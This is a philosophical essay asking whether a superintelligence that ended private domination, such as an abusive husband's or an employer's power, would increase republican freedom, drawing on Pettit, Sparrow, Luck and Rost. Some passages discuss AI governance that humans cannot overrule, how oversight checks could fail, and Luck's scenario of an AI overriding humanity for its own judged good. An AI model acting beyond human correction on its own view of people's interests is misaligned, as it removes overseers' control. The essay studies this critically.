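# Would a superintelligence that ended private domination increase republican freedom?

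## The question and the terms it uses

Republicanism is a tradition of political thought about freedom that began in ancient Rome and resurfaced in the English, American and French revolutions. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have been the main figures in its revival in recent decades. Republicans in this sense (unrelated to the American party) hold that a person is free when nobody has unchecked power over her choices. Someone who has that power makes her unfree even if he never uses it. Republicans call this kind of freedom non-domination.

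Suppose a warehouse worker, Ana, has a manager who cuts her hours when she complains and reminds her that he can fire her at any time. She can't afford to leave. Then a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans, comes to govern the place where she lives. It is benevolent, and it removes the manager's power to punish her for complaining or threaten to do so. But no one, including Ana, can overrule the superintelligence or remove it. If it wanted to treat her as the manager did, or much worse, nothing could stop it.

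Ana is surely better off, but it is harder to say whether she is freer. It is harder still to say whether a whole society is freer when millions of people lose their private masters and everyone acquires the same new one. The net-gain claim is that there would be less domination in total, and so more freedom. Judging it requires fairly exact definitions, because several claims that sound like it are much easier to defend.

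### Interference, domination and basic liberties

The definitions start with a choice, meaning a set of options open to someone. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that another agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Ana's manager removes an option if he locks the room where she meets her union organiser. He replaces one if he makes her lose a shift for complaining. She can still complain, but complaining and losing a shift is a different option. He misrepresents one if he lies to her about what her contract allows. Interference is intentional, so a flood that closes the warehouse limits her choices without interfering in them.

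Unlike a penalty, a bonus for keeping quiet leaves Ana's old options in place and adds another, since she can turn it down. But Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, holds that an offer she can't turn down reduces her freedom as a penalty would, however welcome it is. This matters here because a benevolent superintelligence might make welcome offers that people can't turn down.

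A person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere with them more or less at will, even if that agent never does. In an example of Pettit's that is close to Ana's case, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. In Pettit's terms, she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by his permission.

The phrase "at will" stands for what older texts call arbitrary power. Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, to mean that the power is unchecked. (In other work he prefers "uncontrolled", meaning that the people subject to the power do not control it.) The word has caused much confusion because it sounds like a moral criticism, as if only capricious or unjust power could dominate. Pettit also separates an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, and only the first belongs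 in the definition. The distinction matters for Ana's new protector, the superintelligence. Everything it does might be wise and well meant, so that none of its interference would be arbitrary in the everyday sense, but its power over her could still be arbitrary in the republican sense.

Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about a powerful agent. One is that the agent may interfere, and this worry rises and falls with the probability of interference. The other is simply being in the agent's power, and this worry does not shrink even when the probability is tiny. Domination requires that the agent have the power now. If a tyrant might arise one day, or the neighbours might band together against you, domination is only possible, though that is a reason for precautions.

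Domination in any choice may be somewhat bad, but for Pettit it becomes plainly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties. These are the choices that everyone in a society can exercise at once and that matter for a free life there. Typical examples are speaking one's mind, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs. Taking whatever one wants and driving on whichever side of the road one prefers don't qualify, because people cannot all do these things together. Pettit adds that the choices should remain appealing when many people make them at once, which rules out a liberty to address an assembly whenever one wishes. A society has to define the basic liberties through law and custom, and the definitions will change as technology does.

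Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how secure these liberties must be. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a worker who fears nobody may still fail it because she is at her manager's mercy.

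### The kindly master and the hired agent

The rival view is that freedom is non-interference, which means you are free to the extent that nobody actually gets in your way. Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern statement of this view. He pictured a person facing several doors. The more doors are open, the freer she is, regardless of which one she wants to go through.

Republicans have an old counterexample, a Roman slave whose kindly master never beats him or gives him an order and lets him come and go as he pleases. Nobody interferes with this slave, so he may face less interference than many free citizens, who have to pay taxes and obey magistrates. Yet he is still a slave, and the Romans had no doubt that he lived under *dominatio*, subjection to a *dominus* or master. Pettit makes the same point by adding a doorkeeper to Berlin's image. All the doors are open, but the doorkeeper can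 shut any of them whenever he likes, so anyone who walks through does so because he lets her.

Pettit also gives less dramatic modern examples, such as the husband whom law or custom gives powers that his wife lacks, and the employer who may fire at will. The definition still applies even if the husband or employer is entirely decent and wishes he didn't have the power, because the wife or employee can choose as she wishes only while his goodwill lasts. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, another of Pettit's examples, Torvald has this kind of power over his wife Nora, and on the republican view his goodwill could not make her free.

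So there can be domination without interference. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a woman who overspends hires a bookkeeper to freeze her bank card whenever she goes over budget, and she can dismiss him with a phone call. He interferes with her choices every month, sometimes to her great annoyance, but he does not dominate her, because he has this power only while she wants him to have it.

A careful defender of non-interference could accept this verdict. Pettit credits Berlin, and Thomas Hobbes before him, with assuming that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom only if it is independent of her own will. The two sides disagree about law. Jeremy Bentham thought that every coercive law takes away some liberty, even if the law is well worth having. Republicans compare good law to the bookkeeper, because it interferes with citizens but does not dominate them if they share control of it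 on equal terms. The comparison is a bit generous to the state, because no single citizen can dismiss a government as she could a bookkeeper. She can, however, have an equal share in controlling it, and much of republican constitutional thought is about how large and how real that share must be.

The superintelligence in Ana's case looks much more like the kindly master. It cannot be a hired agent, because nobody can dismiss it.

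### Dominium and imperium

Republicans distinguish private domination, which comes from private parties, from public domination, which comes from the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the Roman terms for these, *dominium* for private domination and *imperium* for public domination. In the standard examples from the literature, slaveholders and the men of a patriarchal society have private power over others, and a tyrant has public power over his subjects.

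Pettit says private domination can occur between spouses, between employers and employees, and between corporations and consumers, or when someone briefly has the chance to harm another person. Poverty makes much of it worse, because people in urgent need will accept terms that put them in someone else's power. His remedy is law, which for him includes criminal, family and employment law, along with enough welfare provision that nobody has to depend on a patron's mercy. Goodwill among the strong cannot replace law, and he expects domination to be widespread where there is no law.

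Republicans fear the state because, as Pettit observes, any state able to protect its citizens from one another is likely to have enough power to dominate them itself. Over the centuries they have worried about this more than about private masters, and their usual example is the all-powerful monarch. Their traditional answer is a mixed constitution, which divides power among several bodies. Pettit adds elections, courts, a free press and open protest in the streets. He treats private domination and state domination as separate problems. Social justice requires that citizens be secure against each other, and political legitimacy requires that they share control of the power that secures them.

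On this scheme the superintelligence's power is public, because it governs. It would abolish dominium by means of an imperium larger than any monarch's. Republicans would welcome the end of the manager's power over Ana but be horrified by the ruler's power, so assessing the net-gain claim requires comparing the two.

### The net-gain claim, step by step

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

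1. Private domination is widespread, and it reaches many people's basic liberties.
2. A superintelligence could end it.
3. The domination that the superintelligence itself adds is smaller than the private domination it ends.
4. Non-domination is a value to promote, which means acting so that there is as much of it as possible overall.
5. So anyone who cares about freedom should welcome such a superintelligence, on grounds of freedom alone.

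The first premise is the least controversial, at least among republicans. The second is stronger than it looks, because ending private domination requires taking power away from kind employers too. If three of ten employers who can fire at will abuse that power, a superintelligence that restrained only those three would end the abuse but leave the other seven with as much power over their workers as before. The section "How a superintelligence would remove private domination" examines both premises with this in mind.

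The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which can fail in several ways. If a benevolent superintelligence did not dominate anyone, the premise would be trivially true, so "Whether the superintelligence would itself dominate" comes first. Ana also may not really have escaped private domination if her escape depends on the will of an unchecked protector ("Whether freedom from private masters can rest on an unchecked protector"). Pettit agrees that domination comes in degrees, since agents differ, for example, in how easily they can interfere and in whether their advantage lasts. But he defines a free person by a protected status that she holds equally with others, rather than by the quantity of undominated choice she enjoys, partly because that quantity is so hard to measure. "How to add up domination of different kinds" discusses what "smaller" can still mean given that definition. "Whether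 subjection to a machine is as bad as subjection to a person" considers whether domination by a machine should count for less, because living under a machine's power may injure a person less than living under a fellow human's.

Premise 4 is about ethics more than quantities. Pettit has treated non-domination as a goal for the state to advance, which helps the argument, but someone might hold instead that one must never impose domination, even to reduce the total. The section "Whether one kind of domination may be accepted to reduce another" covers that dispute. The conclusion also requires a comparison with other alternatives, which the premises do not supply. An arrangement can be better than the present and still be a poor choice if a third would do better than both. The section "Which alternatives the gain must be measured against" covers that comparison.

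### What the claim leaves out, and who has made it

Two other claims are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that people would be happier under the superintelligence. They very likely would be, if it is as benevolent and capable as the case supposes, but Pettit counts the distinction between freedom and happiness among the ordinary assumptions about freedom. Berlin argued for the distinction by pointing out that if being free meant getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. A superintelligence might be very good at helping people to like their circumstances, so their contentment would be poor evidence of their freedom. People can also be in someone's power without knowing it. A woman who finds out years later that her landlord could have evicted her on a whim learns something about how free she was then, whatever she felt at the time.

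The second is that people would suffer less interference. This would be a benefit, and if freedom were non-interference, it would nearly answer the question. William Paley, an associate of Bentham's, thought that an absolute government might leave people as free as the purest democracy does, and Berlin saw "no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule". Pettit's chapter presents both as views that republicans reject. If a superintelligence stopped most violence and coercion, a follower of Paley could call that a gain in freedom without asking who controls the superintelligence. Anyone defending the net-gain claim has to show a gain in freedom under a definition on which that control matters. Interference and domination can also move in opposite directions. For example, a new rule against unfair dismissal interferes with employers who were previously left alone, but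 it reduces domination.

None of the works closest to the question argues that a superintelligence that ended private domination would produce a net gain in republican freedom. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues against welcoming even a benevolent superintelligence. He mentions the many women and employees who live at someone's whim, but only to convey what such a life is like, and he does not ask whether a superintelligence might release them from it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, is more favorable to the prospect, but he grants that people would lose some freedom and argues that the loss might be worth accepting.

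Luck also cites a passage in Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. After setting out how a state should curb both dominium and imperium, Pettit wonders whether the full list is unattainable, and whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a regime. Luck takes this as a sign, though perhaps only a rhetorical one, that Pettit's intuitions are less hostile to a superintelligence than Sparrow's. The passage gives the net-gain claim little support, because the regime Pettit describes keeps its rulers under control, and machine-like creatures who could live within those limits are very different from a machine without them.

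The five-step argument is therefore a reconstruction. Premises 1 and 4 are clearly based on Pettit's work. Premise 2 states one of the great benefits that friendly AI might bring; Sparrow complains that people who list such benefits seldom mention the accompanying loss of freedom. Premise 3 has no direct source, but a republican who accepted the other three would need it to reach the conclusion.

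## How a superintelligence would remove private domination

Ending private domination takes more than ending abuse. In a second case, Ines is married to Karl, who earns all their income, holds the lease on their flat in his name alone and has hit her twice. Suppose a police officer moves into their spare room for a month and Karl behaves well. He still controls the money and the flat, and he can hit her again once the officer leaves. Now suppose instead that any attempt to hit her would fail, that half the money and half the lease were hers, and that none of this depended on Karl's mood. He might be just as angry, but he would no longer have the power to act on it.

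We can tell these situations apart by imagining that Karl comes to want to hurt Ines while his circumstances stay the same. If he would succeed, he dominates her now. His self-restraint doesn't end the domination because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Pettit thinks domination continues until external checks remove the option of interfering, replace it with another, or keep the powerful person from seeing it as an option. An inner obstacle ends it only if it makes him unable to interfere, as a deep neurosis might. So a superintelligence that gave Karl excellent therapy might end the violence without reducing his power to hurt Ines.

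Marriage law in nineteenth-century England gave every husband power of this kind. According to Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017), a husband took over his wife's property, could use force to bring her home if she fled, and faced no punishment for raping her. John Stuart Mill, whom Taylor quotes, admitted that the best husbands would restrain themselves, but argued that laws have to be made with bad men in mind.

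Some philosophers object that republicans count too much as domination, since a caregiver could always push a frail patient down the stairs and it seems odd to say that every caregiver dominates. Marilyn Friedman counts only actual or attempted interference as domination. If she is right, a superintelligence would only have to stop those acts, and premise 2 would be much easier to defend. But then a wife who escapes beatings by flattering her husband and keeping out of his way would not be dominated, which is hard to believe. The better reply is that someone has a power to interfere only if they could do so without sanction. A patient can safely ignore the wishes of a nurse who would certainly go to prison for hurting them. A superintelligence would then have to make sure that nobody could get away with harm, but it would not have to make harm physically impossible.

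### What the official figures count

The most recent global figures on the worst cases of domination come from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), a joint report by the International Labour Organization, the human rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration. Walk Free's *Global findings* page puts the total at 49.6 million people on any given day in 2021. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre, in its summary *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, divides this into 28 million people in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriage, and reports that the total was 10 million higher than in 2016. States impose some of the forced labour, and that part is public domination.

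Violence between partners is even more common. The World Health Organization estimated in November 2025 that 316 million women, 11 percent of those aged 15 or over, had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner in the previous year.

These numbers are enough to support premise 1, but they cover only people whom someone has coerced or attacked. They leave out the worker whose manager could ruin her but hasn't, the wife whose husband has never needed to threaten her, and people who stay safe by appeasing someone. A fall in the numbers is therefore hard to interpret. Taylor reports that nonfatal violence against female partners in the United States fell by 71 percent between 1994 and 2011. Women's incomes and legal position had improved a great deal by then, so many husbands probably lost power over their wives. But the same fall could have happened if husbands had kept all their power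 and used it less.

No official body counts unused power, and counting it would be difficult. One could perhaps count the workers whose employers may dismiss them without giving a reason, or the wives who could not pay rent for three months if they left their husbands. These figures would be far larger than the ones above, and most of the people counted would have a fairly decent employer or husband. A superintelligence would have to change the position of all these people to make premise 2 true.

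### Four ways to take the power away

Taylor explains that Pettit, in a 1996 essay, divides dominating power into a capacity to interfere, impunity in using it, and discretion over when to use it. A superintelligence could remove any of the three, or make it easy for the weaker person to leave. These methods affect the power quite differently, and each works better in some situations than in others.

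The most direct method is to block the act every time. If Karl swings at someone, something catches his arm. If Ana's manager tries to take her off next week's rota for complaining, the payroll system rejects the change. Blocking removes the option, so it works even on people who don't care about the consequences. But it has to be reliable, because if one blow in ten got through, Karl could try again. The superintelligence also has to recognise the act as it happens, which would mean watching people even in their bedrooms. A blow is easy to recognise, but a cut in hours looks the same whether the manager is punishing a complaint or responding to a slow week, so the superintelligence would have to judge his motives.

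Blocking can end domination without anybody noticing. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them. If the superintelligence silently took away Karl's power to hit Ines, she might go on placating him for years when she no longer had good reason to. Pettit also holds that someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere lacks the power to do it, so a superintelligence could apparently free Ana by hiding from her manager that he was able to punish her. This would be easy, but it would mean deceiving him about his options, which is itself a form of interference.

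Penalties leave an act possible but replace the unpenalized option with a penalized one. Suppose Ana's manager expects to save $2,000 by frightening his staff out of complaining, and the fine for retaliation is $20,000. If inspectors catch one offender in fifty, the expected fine is only $400, so retaliation is profitable. A superintelligence that caught every offender would raise the expected fine to $20,000 without changing the law. Most managers would then stop thinking of retaliation as something they could do. Informal penalties work the same way, and Pettit thinks the prospect of being shamed or shunned is sometimes enough to restrain the rich.

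But a penalty only restrains people who are unwilling to accept it. If Karl is so angry that he would accept ten years in prison to hurt Ines, the certainty of prison does not protect her. Republicans can accept some of this risk, because the eyeball test does not require perfect security. In a marriage with a history of violence, a superintelligence would probably need to block the violence as well as punish it. In most workplaces, where the people in charge are motivated by money, guaranteed penalties might be enough.

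Rules that even out bargaining power take away discretion. In the marriage, they could put both names on the lease and pay half of Karl's income into an account that only Ines controls, so he would no longer decide each month whether she has money. In the warehouse, they could require the company to publish its rotas in advance and to justify any dismissal before a panel that includes workers. Taylor notes that republicans have usually favoured such measures, including works councils, unions and the right to strike, where employers have concentrated power. A superintelligence could enforce the rules and give Ana advice as good as the company gets from its lawyers.

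The rules have to bind whoever has the power, who may not be the manager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms assign work, cut hours and sometimes dismiss workers, who usually have no way to contest the result. If Ana's manager only passes on what the scheduling software produces, restraining him does little for her. On the usual republican view, the company dominates her by means of the software, so the rules must restrain the company.

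The last of the four is exit, giving people the right to leave and the resources to do it. Ines can get a divorce on request and has her own income and somewhere to live, while Ana has an income that doesn't depend on having a job, and other employers to choose from. Exit weakens the threats Karl and the manager can make, though it doesn't physically stop them from doing anything. Either man can at most threaten to make things so unpleasant that she leaves, and leaving is no longer a disaster. Both men then have a reason to listen to complaints. Taylor traces the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a hundred customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them.

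The resources to leave matter as much as the right to leave. Wives in most Western countries have been able to divorce without proving fault since the 1960s and 1970s, but as Taylor points out, intimidation, the risk of poverty and the presence of children can still keep a woman in an abusive marriage. He therefore wants shelters, relocation vouchers, job retraining and a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone). If a superintelligence made goods very cheap, all of this could be affordable. But someone would still have to provide it, and a person who could leave any employer because of a payment from the superintelligence would then depend on that payment.

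Some republicans think that being able to leave a job is enough to end domination at work. Cotton's *Lovett’s Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice* discusses Frank Lovett's theory that nobody can dominate you if you can easily leave the relationship. On this theory, even a bad-tempered boss cannot dominate an independently wealthy employee, so Lovett recommends a basic income. Cotton objects that banning the kinds of contract that put workers at an employer's mercy would reduce domination just as well, and that the ideal of non-domination gives no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

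He is right that the ideal does not settle this, but the two policies would fail in different cases. A basic income would do little for a worker who can't bear to leave her job, and a ban on contracts wouldn't help much when an employer breaks the law. Outside work, small children and very frail people cannot leave the people who look after them, and carers need some discretion over meals, medicine and bedtime to provide care at all. Blocking and penalties can limit that discretion, but a superintelligence could remove it completely only by taking over the care.

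### What happened when wives could leave

The best-known test of whether being able to leave protects people who stay comes from American divorce law. If a husband knows that his wife can leave, he should treat her better even if she never does. From around 1970, many states introduced unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Because states did this at different times, Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), could compare 36 states and the District of Columbia, before and after the change, with 14 states that either already had unilateral divorce or never adopted it.

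Stevenson and Wolfers measured domestic violence using household surveys from 1976 and 1985, in which interviewers asked couples how they resolved conflicts. The share of households reporting violence by the husband fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference is about a third of the average rate of 11.7 percent. Divorce rates rose only slightly and briefly, so they concluded that much of the improvement must have come within marriages that continued. They also found that women's suicides fell by 8 to 10 percent on average over the twenty years after a reform, and that killings of women by their partners fell by about 10 percent. They found no discernible effect on men's suicides or on killings of men by their partners.

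This evidence supports exit less strongly than it appears to. By the time of the 1976 survey, 31 states had already changed their laws, so the survey is a poor baseline. More than half of the difference in violence comes from a rise in the comparison states, not a fall in the reforming ones. The surveys also covered only couples living together, so they cannot show how much of the change came from violent couples splitting up. Stevenson and Wolfers themselves warned that the killings may have started to fall before the laws changed.

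Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022), in *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, also found that the original method partly compares states that have just reformed with states that reformed years earlier. If the effects of reform build up slowly, the earlier reformers are still changing and make a bad benchmark. With newer methods and a full set of controls, they found no statistically significant effect on suicide or on killings by partners. Their conclusion that the laws brought women no net benefit seems too strong. Their estimate for women's suicide with controls is a fall of about 7 percent, which is close to the original figure and differs mainly in being less certain. They reproduced the domestic violence results almost exactly but did not re-estimate them with the newer methods.

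Calabresi (2024), in *Don’t Leave Me Alone*, found by contrast that physical violence by partners rose by 7.2 percent between five and nine years after Mexican states introduced unilateral divorce, with no significant effect before or after that period. A possible explanation is that some men use more force when they face losing control. If so, giving Ines a right to leave without also protecting her from Karl could make her less safe for some years.

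None of these studies measures domination directly. A husband's ability to refuse a divorce was itself a power over his wife, and unilateral divorce abolished it as soon as the law took effect, whatever happened to violence later. The studies help to show how men used the powers they still had. The evidence that exit alone reduces violence is weaker than it appeared in 2006, and the Mexican result is a good reason for a superintelligence to combine exit with blocking or penalties.

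### Proposals for an AI in this role

Several writers have described an AI that governs in roughly this way, though none was trying to increase republican freedom. The closest is the Sysop scenario, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and later abandoned. The name comes from the system operator of a shared computer, who decides which users may change which files. In the scenario, a benevolent superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter that humans can reach. It would let people do as they liked with themselves and what is theirs, but would block anything that violated another person without consent. Karl's blow would fail much as an attempt to delete someone else's file would. No human could overrule the Sysop.

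Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an AI Nanny in a 2012 article. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its main purpose would be to keep people from developing dangerous technologies until they better understood how to create a much greater intelligence. It would also help end disease and shortages of food and housing, which would make it easier for Ines and Ana to leave. But it would have no specific instructions about husbands or managers. Goertzel wanted to give it a strong inhibition against actions that most people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and a duty to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People could not enforce either limit, since both would exist only as goals inside the AI.

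The philosopher Nick Bostrom's singleton is a broader idea. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world government would qualify, and so would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Whether anyone could overrule a singleton depends on its form, as voters could replace the leaders of a democratic one. A singleton also need not do anything about private domination, since it could prevent every war and still leave Karl in control of the flat.

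So only the Sysop would deal with private coercion directly, almost entirely by blocking it. That would protect Ines from being hit, but it might do less for Ana, whose manager never touches her and has a contractual right to cut her hours. If the Sysop treats the company's payroll as the company's property, it has no obvious reason to block the cut. To satisfy premise 2, a superintelligence would have to intervene in property and contracts as well as violence.

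### What would survive

Manipulation would be the hardest form of private domination to remove. Suppose Karl tells Ines for years that she is too stupid to hold a job, and she comes to believe him. He has misrepresented her options, which counts as interference on Pettit's definition. To block this, the superintelligence would have to censor what spouses say to each other, and to penalise it, it would have to distinguish a cruel lie from an honest low opinion. An exit is not much use to Ines while she thinks she couldn't manage alone. The superintelligence could tell her the truth and offer her a trial week in a job, which would weaken Karl's hold on her, though perhaps not end it.

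People would also still depend on each other's affection, though this matters less to the argument. Ines might give way to Karl because she wants him to love her. Pettit excludes such cases because her deference does not come from any power Karl has to interfere. Karl might exploit her attachment by threatening to leave, but he has the same right to leave that protects her, and the superintelligence could not take it from him without trapping him in the marriage.

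Theorists disagree about whether social pressure is a form of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sharon Krause's example of her mother, who told her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. No single person controls such a norm. Pettit and Lovett think only agents can dominate, so for them a norm can at most give one person power over another or help hostile people act together. Dorothea Gädeke, by contrast, thinks a society that gives women no say in who they are and what they must do dominates them, even if a particular woman avoids every man who could control her. If Gädeke is right, a superintelligence could protect every woman from every man and still leave some domination in place. To end it, the superintelligence would also have to change what very large numbers of people believe, and it could hardly do that quickly without manipulating them.

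Finally, people could still strike unfair bargains. Suppose Ana has a basic income, good legal advice and ten other job offers. She takes badly paid warehouse work because she likes the people there, and the company makes a large profit from it. Many people would call this exploitation. But if she can leave without loss, Lovett's theory implies that the company does not dominate her, and Cotton takes such cases as evidence that justice requires more than the absence of domination. He may well be right about justice. For the net-gain claim, this means that ending private domination would not end all exploitation. A superintelligence that forbade Ana's bargain would remove one of her options as well as the company's, and would have to defend the ban on grounds of fairness because the company did not dominate her.

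## Whether the superintelligence would itself dominate

To end private domination, a superintelligence would have to watch people at home, judge their motives and overrule husbands and employers. Nobody could stop it from using the same powers for something else. Most people would guess that it dominates everyone under it. There are several arguments that it would not, and if any of them worked, there would be no new domination to weigh against the private domination it ended.

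### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers took control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow observes that most people who worry about this try to work out how to make the computers friendly. He thinks that would not solve the main problem, because even a kind owner has power over its pet.

He relies on Pettit's definition of domination, and Luck sets out the resulting argument in numbered steps, which come down to these:

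- (a) We should want to be free, so we should want nothing to dominate us.
- (b) Whatever can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
- (c) Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
- (d) So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Someone who believes the net-gain claim can accept (b) and (c) and still reject (d). (a) treats domination as something to avoid altogether, while the net-gain claim is about how much of it there is. Since Sparrow doesn't weigh one kind of domination against another, he shows at most that the superintelligence adds some domination. Even that depends on (c), which he defends against several replies.

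### Benevolence and consultation

The simplest reply is that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only when this was in our interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator, since people can act as they wish only while he allows it. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit likewise says that a paternalist dominates you if he interferes according to his own reading of your interests and discounts your reading. Suppose Ines decides to go back to Karl, and the superintelligence locks the door of his flat. It may well be right about him, but she can't make it open the door, and it could just as easily lock her out of anywhere else.

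A more promising reply is that people would decide what they wanted and the superintelligence would work out how to achieve it, much as a government department carries out laws that a parliament has passed. Sparrow thinks this reply has some merit but is not enough. He says power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to citizens and justify itself in terms they accept, and if it fails to convince them, they have to be able to stop it, by overthrowing it if necessary. A superintelligence might listen better than any parliament, but only because it chose to.

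Overthrow may be a less demanding standard than it seems. Few citizens could defeat a modern army, but human rulers depend on other humans. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that people keep a despot in power by paying his taxes and obeying his laws, so they could end his rule by stopping. Pettit objects that people can't stop together unless they have a plan that lets each expect the others to stop too, though rebels have sometimes found one. A superintelligence that did its own policing and ran its own power stations wouldn't need anyone's obedience, so even a perfectly coordinated general strike might achieve nothing.

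A formal right to overrule a superintelligence might not help people much. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) considers a superintelligence with a limited mandate that humans must regularly renew and may suspend or end. Rost compares it with a central bank. A bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its leaders, check whether it has met its inflation target and replace the people in charge, so one check can work when another fails. All these checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that if overseers cannot judge a superintelligence's performance, the checks will fail together.

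Rost somewhat overstates this. Ana doesn't have to follow the superintelligence's reasoning to know that it has closed her warehouse and that she objects, and a vote that really could remove it would give people some control even if they voted unwisely. Rost is more convincing about harms that people can't detect, and about a machine that can shape the statistics people use to judge it. If even a legal power to remove the superintelligence might not work in practice, a promise to consult people is a very weak check.

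### Hardwired limits

The best objection to (c) is that engineers could build the superintelligence so that it never turned against us. Sparrow admits that this idea pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He distinguishes a machine that will never want to harm us from one that could not. We are still in the power of a machine that could harm us if it wanted to, however certain we are that it never will. Its design would preserve our freedom only if it made the machine unable to act against our interests, presumably by making it unable to want to.

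He has three doubts about such a design. A machine with limits on what it can desire might not be a genuine agent, and so might not be truly intelligent. Engineers probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence. And if they did, its fixed idea of our interests might differ from our own idea of them.

The doubt about agency is weak. As Luck replies, most people could not make themselves want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Pettit's own theory also allows this kind of limit, since he accepts that an inner obstacle ends domination if it makes someone unable to interfere. So if a design really made the superintelligence unable to interfere with some basic liberty, the superintelligence would not dominate anyone in the choices that liberty covers. The chance that the design might one day fail would be a risk of future domination, like the risk that a tyrant will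 come to power.

The superintelligence must be able to interfere with Karl and with Ana's manager, so any limit on it would have to protect everyone's basic liberties while still letting it restrain people who threaten them. Pettit says that constitutions and statutes can specify the basic liberties only in fairly abstract terms, and that judges have to keep interpreting them. If Ana pickets the warehouse, for example, someone has to decide whether she is exercising her freedom of association or blocking other people's way to work. If the designers settle every such case in advance, their list will go out of date and nobody will be able to change it. If the superintelligence decides, it can shrink a liberty by reading it narrowly. If human judges decide and their rulings bind the superintelligence, then humans can overrule it, which the net-gain claim assumes they cannot do.

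Sparrow also argues, less persuasively, that nobody could pass the eyeball test with a superintelligence, and that people would pander to it as dogs do to their owners. If the superintelligence were known to be benevolent and immune to flattery, Ana would have no reason to flatter it, though she would still have to defer to it because its decisions would stand. Sparrow also takes the test to show whether people feel dominated, which is not how Pettit uses it.

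### Luck's comparison with God

Luck accepts most of this reasoning but argues against (a). He asks what happens if we replace the superintelligence with God. To avoid relying on any one religion, he borrows a minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, on which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be good, because it would know which action was best and no irrational impulse could stop it from acting on that knowledge.

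All of Sparrow's points seem to apply to God too. God's goodness would not prevent domination any more than a dictator's benevolence does. God might consult us, but we couldn't remove God from power or look God in the eye as equals. Even if God never intervened in the world, the power to do so would be enough for domination. So anyone Sparrow convinces should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks many people would find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would be glad to be wrong.

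A determined republican could accept it. The cases also differ, because people have to decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether to create God. In any case, the comparison gives no reason to think that (c) is false. If people would welcome God despite God's power over them, the natural explanation is that they care about things besides freedom.

Luck's main argument compares two imagined futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself and becomes decadent. Humanity then grows afraid of other civilisations in the galaxy and decides to strike first at any that has a superintelligence or might soon get one. In the first future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the superintelligence can act against human interests, and it stops the attack.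 Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its superintelligence dominates us.

He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free" rather than maximally free, meaning as free as we can be while leaving room for something that would dominate us only for the right reasons. Each time such a superintelligence considered stepping in, it would count the loss of freedom as a reason not to. It would let a parent scold a child a little too harshly but would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

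The aliens make this example more relevant to the net-gain claim than Luck notices. If we count them, the second future probably contains far less domination, because humanity never conquers anyone. Luck doesn't make this calculation; he calls the second future better all things considered and grants that humans are less free in it. And the example shows only that something should be able to stop a galactic war. A superintelligence that a court could overrule might have stopped this one just as well, and it would not need unchecked power over Ana's working hours.

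Luck also supports his view with an analogy to parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power completely would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Luck infers that domination is sometimes permissible. He admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he does not claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself. Without that claim, the analogy is rather weak. Courts can take children away from abusive parents, and children eventually grow up, but humanity would have neither way out of a bad superintelligence's control.

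Sparrow and Luck disagree less than they appear to. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he calls that prospect "threat rather than promise". Both think a superintelligence would take away some of people's freedom, but they disagree about how much this matters. Neither believes the net-gain claim, that people would have more freedom overall. Luck's conclusion could be true even if premise 3 were false, since a superintelligence might reduce freedom overall and still be worth having for other reasons.

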